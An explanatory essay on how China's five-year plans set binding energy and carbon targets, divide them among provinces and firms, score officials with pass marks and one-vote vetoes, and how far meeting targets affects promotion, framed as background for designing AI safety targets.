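# Binding targets and cadre evaluation in China's five-year plans, and what they imply for AI safety targets

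## Five-year plans, binding targets and the officials who answer for them

A five-year plan sets out what China's leadership wants from the economy, public services and the environment over the next five years, and what each part of government is to do about it. The Soviet Union introduced five-year plans in 1928. China's first ran from 1953 to 1957, though it won formal approval only in 1955 (Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, 2021), and the fifteenth covers 2026 to 2030. The early plans were lists of output quotas. A modern plan is mostly prose, with a short table of numerical indicators near the front. Some of these indicators are binding, which means that government must meet them and officials answer for the result. The central leadership uses binding targets to make local officials attend to things they might otherwise neglect. China has set such targets for energy, carbon and pollution, and that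 record is the best guide to what a binding target for AI safety might do.

### Who writes the plans

The "five-year plan", as newspapers call it, is strictly an outline. In the autumn before the period begins, the Communist Party's Central Committee approves a set of recommendations. The State Council, China's cabinet, then organises the drafting, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, does most of it. According to Harris (2026), in *Plenums and Plans in China*, the NDRC descends from a commission modelled on the Soviet Gosplan and took its present name in 2003. The National People's Congress, the legislature, votes on the draft in March. For the current plan, the Central Committee approved the recommendations in October 2025 and the Congress voted on 12 March 2026.

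The legislature's vote is a formality, and the arguments happen earlier. Ji Zou, head of the non-profit Energy Foundation China, told Carbon Brief of a "very fierce" debate in 2020 over the plan for 2021-2025. One camp wanted more low-carbon indicators, while the other wanted fewer binding targets of any kind, to support market reform. The top leadership settled the matter that autumn, months before the legislature met.

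Until this year, a mix of written rules and custom governed the process. Alongside the new plan, the legislature adopted a Law on National Development Plans, which NPC Observer's *NPC 2026* (2026) describes as the first statute to formalise how the plans are drafted, approved and carried out, and the first to give detailed roles to Party documents and bodies. Most of the law codifies existing practice. Once the legislature has approved a plan, changing it requires a proposal from the State Council, the consent of the Party centre and a vote of the legislature's standing committee. The State Council must also evaluate progress at mid-term and again before the period ends, and it submits the final evaluation with the draft of the next plan.

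Heilmann and Melton (2013), in *The Reinvention of Development Planning in China, 1993–2012*, count thousands of other plans below the outline, released in waves through the five years. They see the system more as a cycle of coordination and evaluation than as a single blueprint. Some of these plans cover a sector or a theme. In July 2026, for example, the State Council published an action plan for peaking carbon emissions, and the environment ministry and 18 other national bodies followed with a climate plan. Climate Cooperation China's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan signals a cautious but strategic phase* (2026) summarises both. Every province, city and county also writes its own five-year plan, which has to fit the plan of the level above. Wei (2026), in *Law on National Development Plans*, compares the adopted law with its three drafts and finds that one requirement was added late. Provinces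 must now send their draft plans to the central planners for alignment before their own congresses vote, and file the approved version afterwards. Annual plans then break the main indicators into yearly targets.

### Binding and anticipatory targets

China's binding targets are newer than they seem, and in the 1990s the leadership was moving away from compulsory targets. Heilmann and Melton describe how the Central Committee told planners in 1993 to stop giving orders to departments and regions, the 1996-2000 plan stated its targets as forecasts, and Premier Zhu Rongji had abolished compulsory economic targets by the end of the decade.

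Under the 2001-2005 plan, officials expected growth of 7% a year and got 9.5%. They also expected emissions of major pollutants to fall by 10%, but missed that goal. An internal mid-term review in 2003 prompted a redesign, and the 2006-2010 plan divided its indicators into two classes, one of them binding. Heilmann and Melton see the binding targets as a political means of strengthening the Party's hold over administrators in disputed fields such as environmental protection and land management.

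The Chinese government's *Guidelines of the Eleventh Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development* define anticipatory and binding targets. An anticipatory target (*yuqixing*) is a result the state expects to come mainly through the market, with government supplying favourable conditions. A binding target (*yueshuxing*) is a requirement that the central government places on local governments and its own departments, in public services and other matters of public interest. Government "shall ensure its realization" with public money and administrative power. The duty falls on officials, and it affects firms and households only through what those officials do.

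Of the 22 indicators in that plan, eight were binding:

- total population
- energy use per unit of GDP
- water use per unit of industrial value added
- the area of farmland
- emissions of major pollutants (sulphur dioxide, and chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution)
- forest coverage
- the number of people in the basic urban pension scheme
- coverage of rural cooperative medical care

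The other 14 included GDP, urbanisation, research spending, new jobs and household incomes. Many of the numbers stayed in the table as expectations, so the Financial Times (2006) overstated the change a little when it reported that China was abandoning most numerical economic targets to give "greater play to market forces". The sorting was also somewhat inconsistent, since irrigation efficiency and the reuse of industrial waste were anticipatory even though they seem closely related to the binding water and pollution targets. Average years of schooling, which is binding today, was also anticipatory.

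Because these indicators were binding, they were to count in the performance evaluation of every region and department, and planners were to divide several of them, including farmland, energy use per unit of GDP and pollution, among the provinces. The 2006 text gave the binding indicators "legal force". The 2026 law is worded more cautiously. Article 34 makes carrying out the plan an "important reference" for judging how well localities and departments do their duty, but does not specify how much weight it should have.

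### The ladder of officials

A target set in Beijing can pass down through four levels of local government. The mainland has 31 provincial-level governments, just over 330 cities and other prefectures, about 2,800 counties and urban districts, and nearly 40,000 townships and urban subdistricts. The planning law extends only to the county level, so it doesn't require townships to write five-year plans, though they end up doing much of the work.

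Each level has a government and a Party committee, and the Party secretary outranks the governor, mayor or county head. Local congresses formally elect the heads of government, but the Party chooses the candidates, usually through the Party committee one level up. The centre picks provincial leaders, the province picks city leaders, and so on down. Officials whose careers the Party controls in this way are called cadres. The same city Party committee therefore includes both the people who give a county secretary targets and the people who decide the secretary's next job. In *Deciphering the 15th Five Year Plan*, Hofman (2026) calls the outline an "apex plan". He says its main indicators shape the performance measures of officials at every level, and that meeting them is key to promotion.

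A local leader's formal term is five years, and Party rules allow at most two terms in the same post, but few stay that long. City and county leaders commonly move on after three or four years, often to a different place, because the Party rotates them, partly to stop them from building their own local networks.

### Energy intensity and carbon intensity

Two of the best-studied binding targets are for energy intensity, the energy an economy uses per unit of GDP, and carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide it emits per unit of GDP. Chinese planners measure energy in tonnes of coal equivalent, each equal to the energy in a tonne of standard coal.

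An imaginary county has a GDP of 10 billion yuan, uses 1.2 million tonnes of coal equivalent and emits 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is 1.2 tonnes of coal equivalent and 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per 10,000 yuan of GDP. Five years later, its GDP is 15 billion yuan after inflation, its energy use is 1.44 million tonnes, and its emissions are 3.24 million tonnes, having grown more slowly than energy use because of some new wind farms. Energy intensity has fallen 20%, to 0.96 tonnes per 10,000 yuan, and carbon intensity has fallen 28%, to 2.16 tonnes, even though the county uses 20% more energy and emits 8% more carbon dioxide than before.

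The national figures for 2006-2010 were close to these. An NDRC official, He (2006), gave the goal as 0.98 tonnes of coal equivalent per 10,000 yuan by 2010, about 20% below the 2005 level, or a cut of 4.4% a year.

An intensity target therefore lets total emissions rise if the economy grows fast enough. The plan for 2026-2030 sets a target of a 17% cut in carbon intensity. Emissions would fall under that target only if GDP grew by less than about 3.8% a year, and the government's growth target for 2026 is 4.5 to 5%. If GDP grew at that pace for five years and the intensity target was met exactly, emissions would rise by 3 to 6%. Lauri Myllyvirta, an analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, gives the same range in *Q&A* (Patel, 2026). Because intensity is a ratio, a county can improve it by saving energy, raising its GDP, or overstating its GDP.

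### The indicators for 2026-2030

The current plan has 20 main indicators, eight of them binding. The table follows the list in chapter 3 of EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from a technical-assistance project on Chinese legal reform. Where two figures appear, the first is the level in 2025 (2024 for the digital economy and forests) and the second is the goal for 2030.

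| Category | Indicator | Goal | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic development | 1. GDP growth | "Reasonable range", with a target each year | Anticipatory |
| | 2. Growth of labour productivity | Faster than GDP | Anticipatory |
| | 3. Urban share of permanent residents | 67.9% to 71% | Anticipatory |
| Innovation | 4. Growth of research and development spending | Above 7% a year | Anticipatory |
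| | 5. High-value patents per 10,000 people | 16 to above 22 | Anticipatory |
| | 6. Core digital industries, share of GDP | 10.5% to 12.5% | Anticipatory |
| People's wellbeing | 7. Urban unemployment (survey) | Below 5.5% | Anticipatory |
| | 8. Growth of disposable income per head | In step with GDP | Anticipatory |
| | 9. Average schooling of working-age people | 11.3 to 11.7 years | **Binding** |
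| | 10. Doctors and nurses per 1,000 people | 3.1 to 3.7; 4.3 to 5.1 | Anticipatory |
| | 11. Nursing beds, share of beds in elderly care institutions | 68% to 73% | Anticipatory |
| | 12. Nursery enrolment under age 3 | Up 6 percentage points | Anticipatory |
| | 13. Life expectancy | 79.25 to 80 years | Anticipatory |
| Green and low-carbon | 14. Carbon intensity | Down 17% over five years | **Binding** |
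| | 15. Non-fossil share of energy use | 21.7% to 25% | **Binding** |
| | 16. Fine particles (PM2.5) in city air, micrograms per cubic metre | 28 to below 27 | **Binding** |
| | 17. Surface water of Grade III or better | 80% to 85% | **Binding** |
| | 18. Forest coverage | 25.1% to 25.8% | **Binding** |
| Security | 19. Grain production capacity | 695 to about 725 million tonnes | **Binding** |
| | 20. Energy production capacity, coal equivalent | 5.13 to 5.8 billion tonnes | **Binding** |

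Hofman counts 21 because he counts doctors and nurses separately. By his count, the 2016-2020 plan had the longest table, with 33 indicators, almost 60% of them binding. So the leadership now holds officials to fewer indicators than it did a decade ago. Energy intensity, binding since 2006, is no longer in the table, and Patel notes that no absolute cap on emissions has replaced it.

Targets are divided into binding and non-binding much as they were in 2006. All the environment and security targets are binding, and none of the economic development or innovation targets are. Some binding goals can conflict. The same provincial leaders must help raise energy production capacity by 13% and cut carbon per unit of GDP by 17%, which is harder if the new capacity is coal rather than wind and solar. The table omits the aim of curbing serious accidents, which appears in the outline's text without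 a number. It also has no indicator that directly measures AI or AI safety, although artificial intelligence comes up more often than any other policy term Hofman searched for.

### Long plans and short postings

A county Party secretary who takes office in 2027 and moves on in 2030 would inherit her share of the binding targets from a plan settled before she arrived. The mid-term evaluation would fall around her second year, and the final evaluation would reach the legislature in March 2031, when she is already running another place. If she spent the county's money on replanting hillsides or refitting a power station, her budget would bear the cost, but much of the benefit would come under her successor. A new industrial park, by contrast, would be visible to her superiors before she left.

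The leadership knows this. The 2006 plan already warned against being "impatient for success". Twenty years later, China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026) lists faults that the planning law is meant to fix, including plans that change whenever the leaders do and showpiece projects driven by a single local boss. The Party has paired the law with a campaign for a "correct view of political achievement", meaning durable results over quick and visible ones. The campaign is aimed first at leaders at county level and above, and China Policy notes that it is not the first such appeal.

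A second difficulty is that the city committee that judges the secretary cannot directly observe energy intensity or forest coverage. It relies largely on figures that firms and townships report through county bureaus whose budgets and senior posts the county leadership controls. The centre wants results that may take ten years or more to appear, but it depends on officials who will leave after four years and who supply much of the data their superiors use to judge them.

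## From a national target to an official's score

China's leaders set a national target of cutting energy intensity by 20% for 2006-2010, which no one official could deliver. To make particular people answer for it, they used the target responsibility system, in which each level of government divides a target among the governments and firms below it and names who is responsible for each share. *Energy and CO2 Intensity Reduction Policies in China* (Jin, Kuramochi and Asuka, 2013) traces the system's use for the new binding targets to a 2006 State Council document.

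The cut was ambitious, though China had managed similar ones before. Levine, Price and colleagues report in *Assessment of China's Energy-Saving and Emission-Reduction Accomplishments and Opportunities* that energy intensity fell by an average of 5% a year between 1980 and 2002. Intensity then rose, and under the plan, officials had to return almost immediately to near the old rate of decline.

### Sharing out the 20%

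Each province's target depended partly on what the province proposed. If it proposed a cut above the national average, the NDRC accepted the figure. If it proposed less, or nothing, the NDRC negotiated, taking account of the province's wealth, industries and energy use. The State Council approved the result. *Target Allocation Methodology for China's Provinces* (Ohshita, Price and Tian, 2011) describes the process as rapid assessment and negotiation. Jin and colleagues list the final targets, which the table below groups by size.

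| Cut required, 2005-2010 | Provinces |
|---|---|
| 22% | Inner Mongolia, Jilin, Shandong, Shanxi |
| 20% | Anhui, Beijing, Chongqing, Gansu, Guizhou, Hebei, Heilongjiang, Henan, Hubei, Hunan, Jiangsu, Jiangxi, Liaoning, Ningxia, Shaanxi, Shanghai, Sichuan, Tianjin, Xinjiang, Zhejiang |
| 17% | Qinghai, Yunnan |
| 16% | Fujian, Guangdong |
| 15% | Guangxi |
| 12% | Hainan, Tibet |

So 20 of the 31 provinces got the national figure. Jilin started with a higher target of 30%, and Inner Mongolia and Shanxi with 25%. The NDRC didn't object, because neither it nor the provinces yet understood what such targets would involve. After a mid-term evaluation in 2008 showed that these three provinces could not reach their targets, the targets came down to 22%.

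### Cities, counties and firms

Provinces then divided their shares among cities, and cities among counties. The best evidence on this stage comes from the next two plans. For *Allocation of Environmental Targets in China*, Kostka and Goron (2020) collected planning documents from every level and conducted 58 interviews in 2012 in three cities across Hunan, Jiangsu and Shandong. Jinan, the capital of Shandong, received a 17% target for 2011-2015 and passed on exactly 17% to each of its ten counties and districts. One county in Hunan set itself an annual cut of 3.43%, which compounds to 16% over five years. A neighbouring county began at 5% and tapered to 3.5% because its officials expected the easy savings to run out. Most of the county bureaus did not pass energy targets on to townships.

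Firms also received shares of the target. The "Top-1000" programme covered the 998 largest industrial energy users, which each consumed more than 180,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year and together accounted for a third of China's energy use. Their joint goal was to save 100 million tonnes. A parallel programme closed small and outdated power stations, steelworks, cement kilns and other plants, and planners expected it to save another 118 million tonnes.

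At each of the upper levels, someone signed a commitment. Beijing Review (2007) reported that by early 2007 the central government had signed agreements on energy saving and pollution with 30 provinces, several central firms and the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state body that runs farms, factories and towns in the far west. Firms that used a lot of energy submitted pledges to their provincial governments, except for state-run firms in the Top-1000 programme, which submitted theirs to the NDRC.

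That exception left provincial governments supervising big state firms that they did not control, even though those firms' energy use could decide whether a province met its own target. Jin and colleagues note that local governments often could not even get energy statistics from the firms.

### "Neither fair nor efficient"

Kostka and Goron's subtitle describes this system of allocation as "Neither Fair Nor Efficient". An efficient allocation saves a given amount of energy at the lowest total cost. This requires the last tonne saved to cost about the same everywhere, so places with plenty of cheap savings left should make larger cuts. A fair allocation considers who can bear the cost and who has already done a lot. Near-uniform targets take little account of either efficiency or fairness. In 2005 Beijing used 0.80 tonnes of coal equivalent per 10,000 yuan of GDP and Ningxia, a poor coal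 region, used 4.14, yet both had to cut that figure by 20%.

Later plans changed this only a little. For 2011-2015, 22 provinces had energy and carbon targets within one percentage point of the national ones. In Shandong, the port of Qingdao had five times the GDP per head of rural Heze, yet for 2016-2020 the province gave Heze a slightly higher target (17%) than Qingdao (16%). When local governments made exceptions, they tended to favour industry. Jinan eventually gave its industrial zone a target of 14%, while its other districts had 16 to 18%, and Yancheng, in Jiangsu, set easier targets for coastal counties where it wanted harbours to grow.

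Kostka and Goron blame politics and a lack of information. The head of one city's economic commission told them that he couldn't verify firms' energy figures. The only official in charge of water management at a city water bureau had no time to visit firms or counties and mainly wrote documents in the office. Officials in that position can't work out where savings are cheapest, and a single target for everyone is at least quick to choose and easy to defend.

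Even with better data, dividing the national target among provinces would be a political decision about how much room poor provinces should have to grow. Ohshita and colleagues built several allocations that each add up to a 20% national cut. Gansu, a poor province in the north-west, would have to cut by 21% in a scenario based on past trends and targeted savings, but by 13% in one that allows for its low GDP. Guangdong would have to cut by 17% in the first scenario and 22% in the second. I think the stronger part of the criticism is that officials never published the reasons for their choice, so a county with a bad target had no reasoning to challenge.

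The centre responded by having the NDRC exchange proposals with each province over three rounds, and targets for 2011-2015 ranged from 10% to 18%. Even so, planners conceded in a later official scheme for controlling energy use, *完善能源消费强度和总量双控制度方案*, that caps on total use were too rigid and that too few controls varied by place.

### The 2007 scores and the one-vote veto

Energy intensity fell by only 1.23% in 2006 and 3.66% in 2007, according to China Daily (2008). On those figures, the country would have needed cuts of 5.6% a year for the next three years to reach the 20% target. In 2007, during this slow start, the State Council issued detailed rules for evaluating the provinces.

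Under the 2007 scheme, a province could earn up to 100 points a year, 40 for results and 60 for measures taken. A province that fully met its annual target got all 40 results points, one that got 90% of the way got 36, one that got halfway got 20, and one that got less than halfway got none. The province wrote a report on its own performance and attached supporting documents, and a central team reviewed them and replied with formal comments.

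There is a reasonable case for giving most of the points to measures. Energy intensity depends partly on things no governor controls, such as a recession or the price of steel, while a governor can decide whether to close a kiln. But measures are also easier to carry out just for show. For example, the Shaanxi Development and Reform Commission marked the carbon work of the province's cities in 2011-2015 on a 100-point score sheet, the *各市区人民政府万元GDP二氧化碳排放降低目标责任考核评分表*. Half of the points were for carbon intensity, but a city could also earn 2 points for compiling a greenhouse gas inventory, 2 for writing a low-carbon plan and 2 for handing in its self-assessment on time.

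On points alone, a province that got only halfway to its energy target but had perfect marks for measures would have scored 80. The one-vote veto was meant to prevent such results by making failure on one designated target cancel good results on all the others. In the energy scheme, as Jin and colleagues describe it, officials who missed the target lost their eligibility for annual awards and honours, however high their overall score. The rule covered governors, mayors, county heads and their deputies, and the heads of state firms in the Top-1000 programme.

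The centre could also refuse to approve new investment projects in a failing province, or reduce its support for local infrastructure. Since growth mattered to local leaders' careers as well, Jin and colleagues think these penalties were a real threat. Officials could lose their jobs for false reporting. Researchers disagree about how much the scores themselves affected promotion.

### The 2026 carbon assessment

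In April 2026 the Party centre and the State Council issued a new system for judging provinces on carbon, starting with their results for 2026. Xinhua's *China issues assessment measures for carbon peak, neutrality goals* (2026) summarises it in English, and its *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《碳达峰碳中和综合评价考核办法》* (2026) gives the full text in Chinese.

The Central Organization Department, the Party's personnel department, guides the assessment, and the NDRC carries it out. Party secretaries and governors share the responsibility. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, approved the measures. In China Policy's *carbon control indicators to evaluate Party officials*, Wu Hongjie of the China Carbon Neutrality 50 Forum calls such approval extremely rare in climate policy.

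Five "control indicators" carry the most weight:

- total carbon emissions
- the cut in carbon intensity
- total coal consumption
- total oil consumption
- the non-fossil share of energy use

The assessment holds provincial leaders accountable for total emissions, coal, oil, carbon intensity and the non-fossil share. Only the last two appear in the five-year plan's own table of binding targets.

Another nine "supporting indicators" cover energy saving, industry, construction, transport, public institutions and carbon trading. China Policy names two of them: the share of clean energy in new electricity use, and emission control in the industries in the national carbon market.

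Each province first writes its own action plan for reaching the carbon peak, with five-year and annual targets. The NDRC reviews it against the national goals, and the Party centre and State Council give final approval. After that, the assessment runs once a year, always in the year after the results it covers:

1. The province assesses itself and reports to the Party centre and the State Council.
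2. The department in charge of each indicator marks the province as having met it or missed it. For every miss, it writes an opinion on the causes and suggests improvements.
3. The NDRC checks progress and the truth of the data on the spot, through sample inspections or outside verifiers.
4. The NDRC proposes a rating after consulting the Central Organization Department, and the Party centre and State Council decide.
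5. The province receives the result, and so does the Party's discipline inspectorate.

A province is rated "excellent" if it meets all 14 indicators. It is "qualified" if it meets all five control indicators but misses one or two supporting indicators, and "unqualified" if it misses any control indicator or at least three supporting ones.

A province rated "excellent" gets public praise. One rated "qualified" that missed a target gets a warning notice. One rated "unqualified" has 30 working days to send the Party centre and the State Council a written report with corrective measures and deadlines. If it then fails to correct the problems in time, the Central Organization Department and the NDRC may summon and formally admonish its leaders. The ratings are an "important reference" for appraising and appointing provincial leaders. The planning law uses the same phrase, and in both cases it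 carries no fixed weight. Serious dereliction of duty can lead to disciplinary action.

A province is automatically rated unqualified if false reports, concealment or doctored data have seriously distorted its result, and the people responsible face punishment. The automatic rating doesn't deter a province that has just missed its coal limit from falsifying the figure, because it would also be rated unqualified if it reported the true one. Its officials risk only personal punishment, and only if someone finds out.

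The centre has kept some discretion. When the NDRC proposes a province's rating, it can allow for a natural disaster or other emergency that affected the results, but it must explain this separately to the leadership. It can also adjust the indicators over time. Tian Zhiyu, who worked on the 2011 allocation study with Ohshita and Price, told the 21st Century Business Herald that the measures emphasise fairness because provinces differ so much in resources, industry and development. Excerpts from the interview appear in China Daily's *New measures to advance dual-carbon goals* (2026). A province still protects itself mainly by negotiating its target at the start, because the rating isn't adjusted for how hard that target was.

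pv magazine describes the system as stricter than earlier ones because it replaces points with pass or fail. That is right, but the earlier carbon scheme was already less forgiving than its points suggested. Under the rules for 2011-2015, *单位国内生产总值二氧化碳排放降低目标责任考核评估办法*, a province needed 60 points out of 100 to qualify and 90 to be excellent. However, if it missed either its annual carbon-intensity target or its cumulative one, it was unqualified whatever its total. The 2026 measures raise the number of such vetoes from two to five and abolish partial credit. Points survive elsewhere. In May 2026 the leadership also introduced a broader environmental assessment on a 100-point scale, with public satisfaction among its categories, as Climate Cooperation China's *China establishes assessment system for carbon peaking and carbon neutrality targets* explains.

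### A near miss on coal

Suppose Province A has a coal limit of 200 million tonnes and burns 201 million, but does better than required on the other 13 indicators. Province B only just meets its five control indicators and seven of the supporting ones, and gets halfway to its goals on the remaining two.

For comparison, a simple weighted average could give each control indicator 11 points and each supporting indicator 5, for a total of 100. These weights are invented. A province would get credit in proportion to how close it came to each goal, with no bonus for exceeding it. Province A would get 99.5% of the 11 points for coal (200 divided by 201) and full marks for everything else.

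| | Province A | Province B |
|---|---|---|
| Control indicators | Misses coal by 0.5%, beats the other four | Just meets all five |
| Supporting indicators | Beats all nine | Just meets seven, gets halfway on two |
| Weighted average | 99.9 | 95 |
| Rating under the 2026 rule | Unqualified | Qualified |

A ranks above B under the weighted average but below B under the 2026 rule. Even if A lost all 11 points for coal because of the miss, it would still score 89.

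A veto stops provinces from making up for a missed goal by doing well on others, which an average allows. If every province offset excess coal with good marks on buildings and transport, coal use would not peak on time, even though no province had scored badly. A veto is also easy to understand and leaves fewer weights to argue about. It does seem harsh on Province A, whose total emissions were below its limit despite the extra coal.

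The drawback is that the size of a miss doesn't affect the rating. Province A would get the same rating if it burned 240 million tonnes. Once its leaders know in November that they will miss the limit, the rating gives them no reason to burn less in December. If they think they can just barely meet the limit, they have a strong reason to do almost anything to meet it. Dong Xiucheng, an economist quoted by China Policy, warns that some places may resort to crude cuts in production.

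### What scoring does to effort

Economists have studied these problems mostly in firms and schools, but the reasoning carries over to officials. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the best-known model in 1991. In it, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. With two tasks, the worker's pay is

pay = w + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂

where w is a fixed wage, x₁ and x₂ are imperfect measures of the effort put into each task, and a₁ and a₂ are the rewards per unit measured. In the simplest version, the worker gets equally tired from either task and so cares only about total effort. All the effort then goes to whichever task pays more. If the employer cannot measure the second task at all, a₂ is zero, and any reward for the first task, however small, draws effort away from the second.

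Holmström and Milgrom also assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and don't much mind how they divide it between tasks. They conclude that if the unmeasured task is important enough, the best reward for the measured one may be zero. In one of their examples, a teacher paid according to pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and clear writing because the test does not cover them.

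For a county secretary, energy use per unit of GDP is easy to measure, like a test score, while the survival of newly planted trees over 20 years is harder to measure, like a student's curiosity. Adding indicators helps only if they measure what was missing. Shaanxi's 2 points for a low-carbon plan reward officials for having a document, so they may just add another measured task that competes for the same time. The strong result also depends on the two tasks competing. Closing an old coal boiler both saves energy and cleans the air, so a binding target for one can help with the other. Officials are most likely to neglect unmeasured work when it has little in common with the measured work.

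A pass mark causes a different problem. Because the reward jumps at the mark, officials who expect to finish close to it gain the most from extra effort. An official who is far behind may give up, and one who is safely past it can turn to something else. Results for 2006-2010 fit this pattern. According to the figures in Jin and colleagues, 30 of the 31 provinces met their targets, 23 of them by less than half a percentage point. Zhejiang and Liaoning both had to cut by 20% and reported 20.01%. Xinjiang, the only province to miss its target, cut by 8.91% when it also had to cut by 20%.

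Some provinces reported large gains in the last year. Ohshita and colleagues give Qinghai's reported cut as 11% by the end of 2009. A year later it was 17.04%, against a target of 17%. Revisions to the statistics may explain some of the jump. Bunching like this can come from well-judged effort, last-minute shutdowns or adjusted figures, but I doubt that careful planning alone would put so many provinces so close to their targets. There was some reward for going further, since the statistics bureau published the ten provinces that had most exceeded their targets. Beijing reached 26.59%, but few other provinces went far beyond their targets.

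The ratchet effect arises when superiors respond to a good result by setting a harder target next time, which gives officials a reason to hold something back. Suppose a county is required to cut its energy intensity by 4% this year but could cut it by 6%, and next year's target will equal this year's result. If it cuts by 6%, it will have to find another 6% next year after using up its easiest savings. If it stops at 4%, it will need only another 4% and will still have some easy savings left.

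China's percentage targets have a mild ratchet effect because each plan measures cuts from the level a province reached at the end of the last one. Beijing's extra savings before 2010 lowered its starting point for 2011-2015, and it got no credit for them. But better performance did not simply lead to a higher target. Beijing's new target was 17%, slightly lower than the 18% for Shanghai and Zhejiang, which had only just met their previous targets. Xinjiang, which had missed its target, got 10%. Kostka and Goron cite research finding that wealth and environmental priority best explain the 2011-2015 targets.

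Short postings also weaken the ratchet. A county secretary who expects to leave in three years has more reason to make easy cuts now than to save them for the next plan, when a successor would get the benefit.

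## Whether meeting targets brings promotion

Scores and vetoes can only influence officials who think their careers depend on them. To test whether careers depend on results, economists and political scientists have collected officials' career histories and checked who was promoted. Most of them measured performance by GDP growth, which is an anticipatory target rather than a binding one, but has figures for every place and year. There is less evidence on energy and pollution targets, and it is easier to interpret once the debate over growth is clear.

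### Growth and connections in the provinces

*Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) followed top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995. Leaders whose provincial economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose office. Many researchers came to see local government as a tournament in which leaders of the same rank compete on growth and the winner is promoted.

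The result has not held up well. *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (Su and Tao, 2024) reports that in 2010 a team corrected some errors in the data and could no longer reproduce it. (Su and Tao both belonged to that team, so they are not neutral.) Later provincial studies contradict one another. In 2012 Choi found that growth helped Party secretaries but not governors. When Choi, Givens and MacDonald later added data up to 2018, the effect disappeared. In 2019 Chen and Kung found that growth was rewarded for heads of government but not for Party secretaries. Rewarding only one of the two leaders would be odd if growth decided careers, since both are responsible for the same province.

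Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, studied promotion at a higher level, within the Central Committee. They found no sign that fast growth brought higher rank at any of the party congresses they studied. Ties to top leaders, education and the revenue a province collected all mattered. Collecting revenue is a kind of performance, so results counted as well as connections. The leadership seems to have rewarded results that met its own immediate needs.

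Su and Tao's own study covers every provincial Party secretary and governor from 1978 to 2020, about 2,600 observations, one for each post in each year. In an average year, about 11% of these leaders won promotion. Su and Tao compared each province's growth under its current leader with growth elsewhere. They counted a provincial leader as connected to China's paramount leader of the time if the two had worked in the same place and organisation, at a similar rank, for at least a year.

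Growth made no measurable difference to promotion. A work tie to the paramount leader raised the yearly chance of promotion by 7.5 percentage points, but sharing a university or home province with the leader did not raise it.

Talented and ambitious officials may attract patrons, but they might have risen without them. So Su and Tao also compared the same official at different times. Someone who had worked with Jiang Zemin, for example, lost that tie to the top when Hu Jintao took over, but kept the same abilities. In this comparison, having a tie added 17.5 points. The estimate is rough because only about a tenth of the observations involve a connected leader, and anything from about 5 to 30 points would fit the data.

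The finding on growth is also somewhat uncertain. Su and Tao's simpler model is still consistent with a gain of about 1.5 percentage points in a leader's yearly chance of promotion if the province grows faster than roughly five in six of the others. That would be much smaller than the gain from a tie, but not negligible.

### Cities and counties

Provincial leaders are candidates for the inner circle, so loyalty may count for more among them than among lower-level officials. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018) tested this with data on provinces, cities and counties from 1999 to 2007. According to Su and Tao's summary, economic performance improved the prospects of county Party secretaries and county heads, but was associated with worse prospects for provincial Party secretaries. A work tie to the Party secretary one level up helped both provincial and county secretaries.

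Michael Wiebe is the most thorough sceptic of a link between growth and promotion at city level. For *Essays in Chinese political economy* (2020), he collected data on city leaders and found no link, whichever definition of promotion, measure of growth or statistical model he used. He also reanalysed five published papers that had reported one. Their results depended on data errors or particular modelling choices, and disappeared under reasonable alternatives.

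When a statistics blog published Wiebe's summary, *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), one reader objected that a capable leader who often moves between cities may end up with an average growth record. Wiebe answered that one of the papers he had reanalysed used those moves to separate a leader's effect from a city's. He added that the paper should have included a check of whether its data could detect effects of a plausible size. The same doubt applies to his own result, because his data could be too noisy to reveal a small effect of growth on promotion.

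If growth doesn't bring promotion, officials need some other reason to pursue it. Wiebe mentions money as a possible reason, because a 1994 tax reform moved revenue from local governments to the centre and growth was a way to make up the shortfall.

He did find some evidence that growth helps county leaders. Su and Tao reject the idea that promotion depends on patronage at the top and merit lower down. They argue that county leaders need loyal allies as much as anyone does, and cite fieldwork in one county where the local elite manipulated the assessments. But their data don't go below the provincial level, and the studies that include counties tend to find that growth does matter there. On balance, growth has probably helped some county officials get promoted, but it has not clearly helped anyone above them.

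Part of the disagreement may come from treating promotion as a single event. *Time Is Power* (2021) instead measures how long officials take to rise. Those with good economic results rose faster, but the Party sets age limits for each rank, and the time saved was generally too little for local leaders to overcome them. An official can therefore be promoted early for good results and still retire at about the same level as others.

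### Why the evidence is hard to read

It is hard to tell whether good results lead to promotion, because the Party chooses which officials run which provinces. An ideal experiment would assign both the officials and their results at random. Of the leaders who ran Shanghai between 1978 and 2020, 68% were later promoted, compared with 11% in Ningxia. The Party may send its favourites to Shanghai, or running Shanghai may itself improve a leader's chances. To deal with this, researchers usually compare leaders within the same province, but that doesn't help if the Party sends stronger candidates to a province just as its economy is picking up.

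Connections cause a similar problem. A patron in Beijing can send a province money or favourable policies, which raise its growth, and can also promote its leader. The leader's growth record would then appear to explain a promotion that the patron arranged. Researchers can allow for this only if they can identify patrons, and they do so in very different ways. By Su and Tao's definition, 32% of provincial leaders had a work tie to someone on the Politburo Standing Committee. Landry, Lü and Duan also counted people whom a patron had appointed to their current jobs, and by their definition 55% of provincial Party secretaries and 39% of governors were connected.

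The performance figures may also be false. *The Limits of Meritocracy* tests this with the one-child policy, which mayors had to enforce and report on themselves. Mayors who reported better results were more likely to be promoted, but the link disappeared when the researchers used a measure that mayors could not manipulate. The paper concludes that the government wanted to reward merit but underestimated how hard the reports were to verify. The evidence fits that explanation better than the more cynical one, that the government only wanted to look meritocratic. This may be the most worrying result in the literature for anyone designing a target, because the system appears to have worked as intended and still promoted the wrong people.

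### Promotion under Xi Jinping

Xi became Party leader in 2012 and began a crackdown on corruption that removed many officials. The crackdown could have changed what counts for promotion, but Wiebe found no such change among city leaders.

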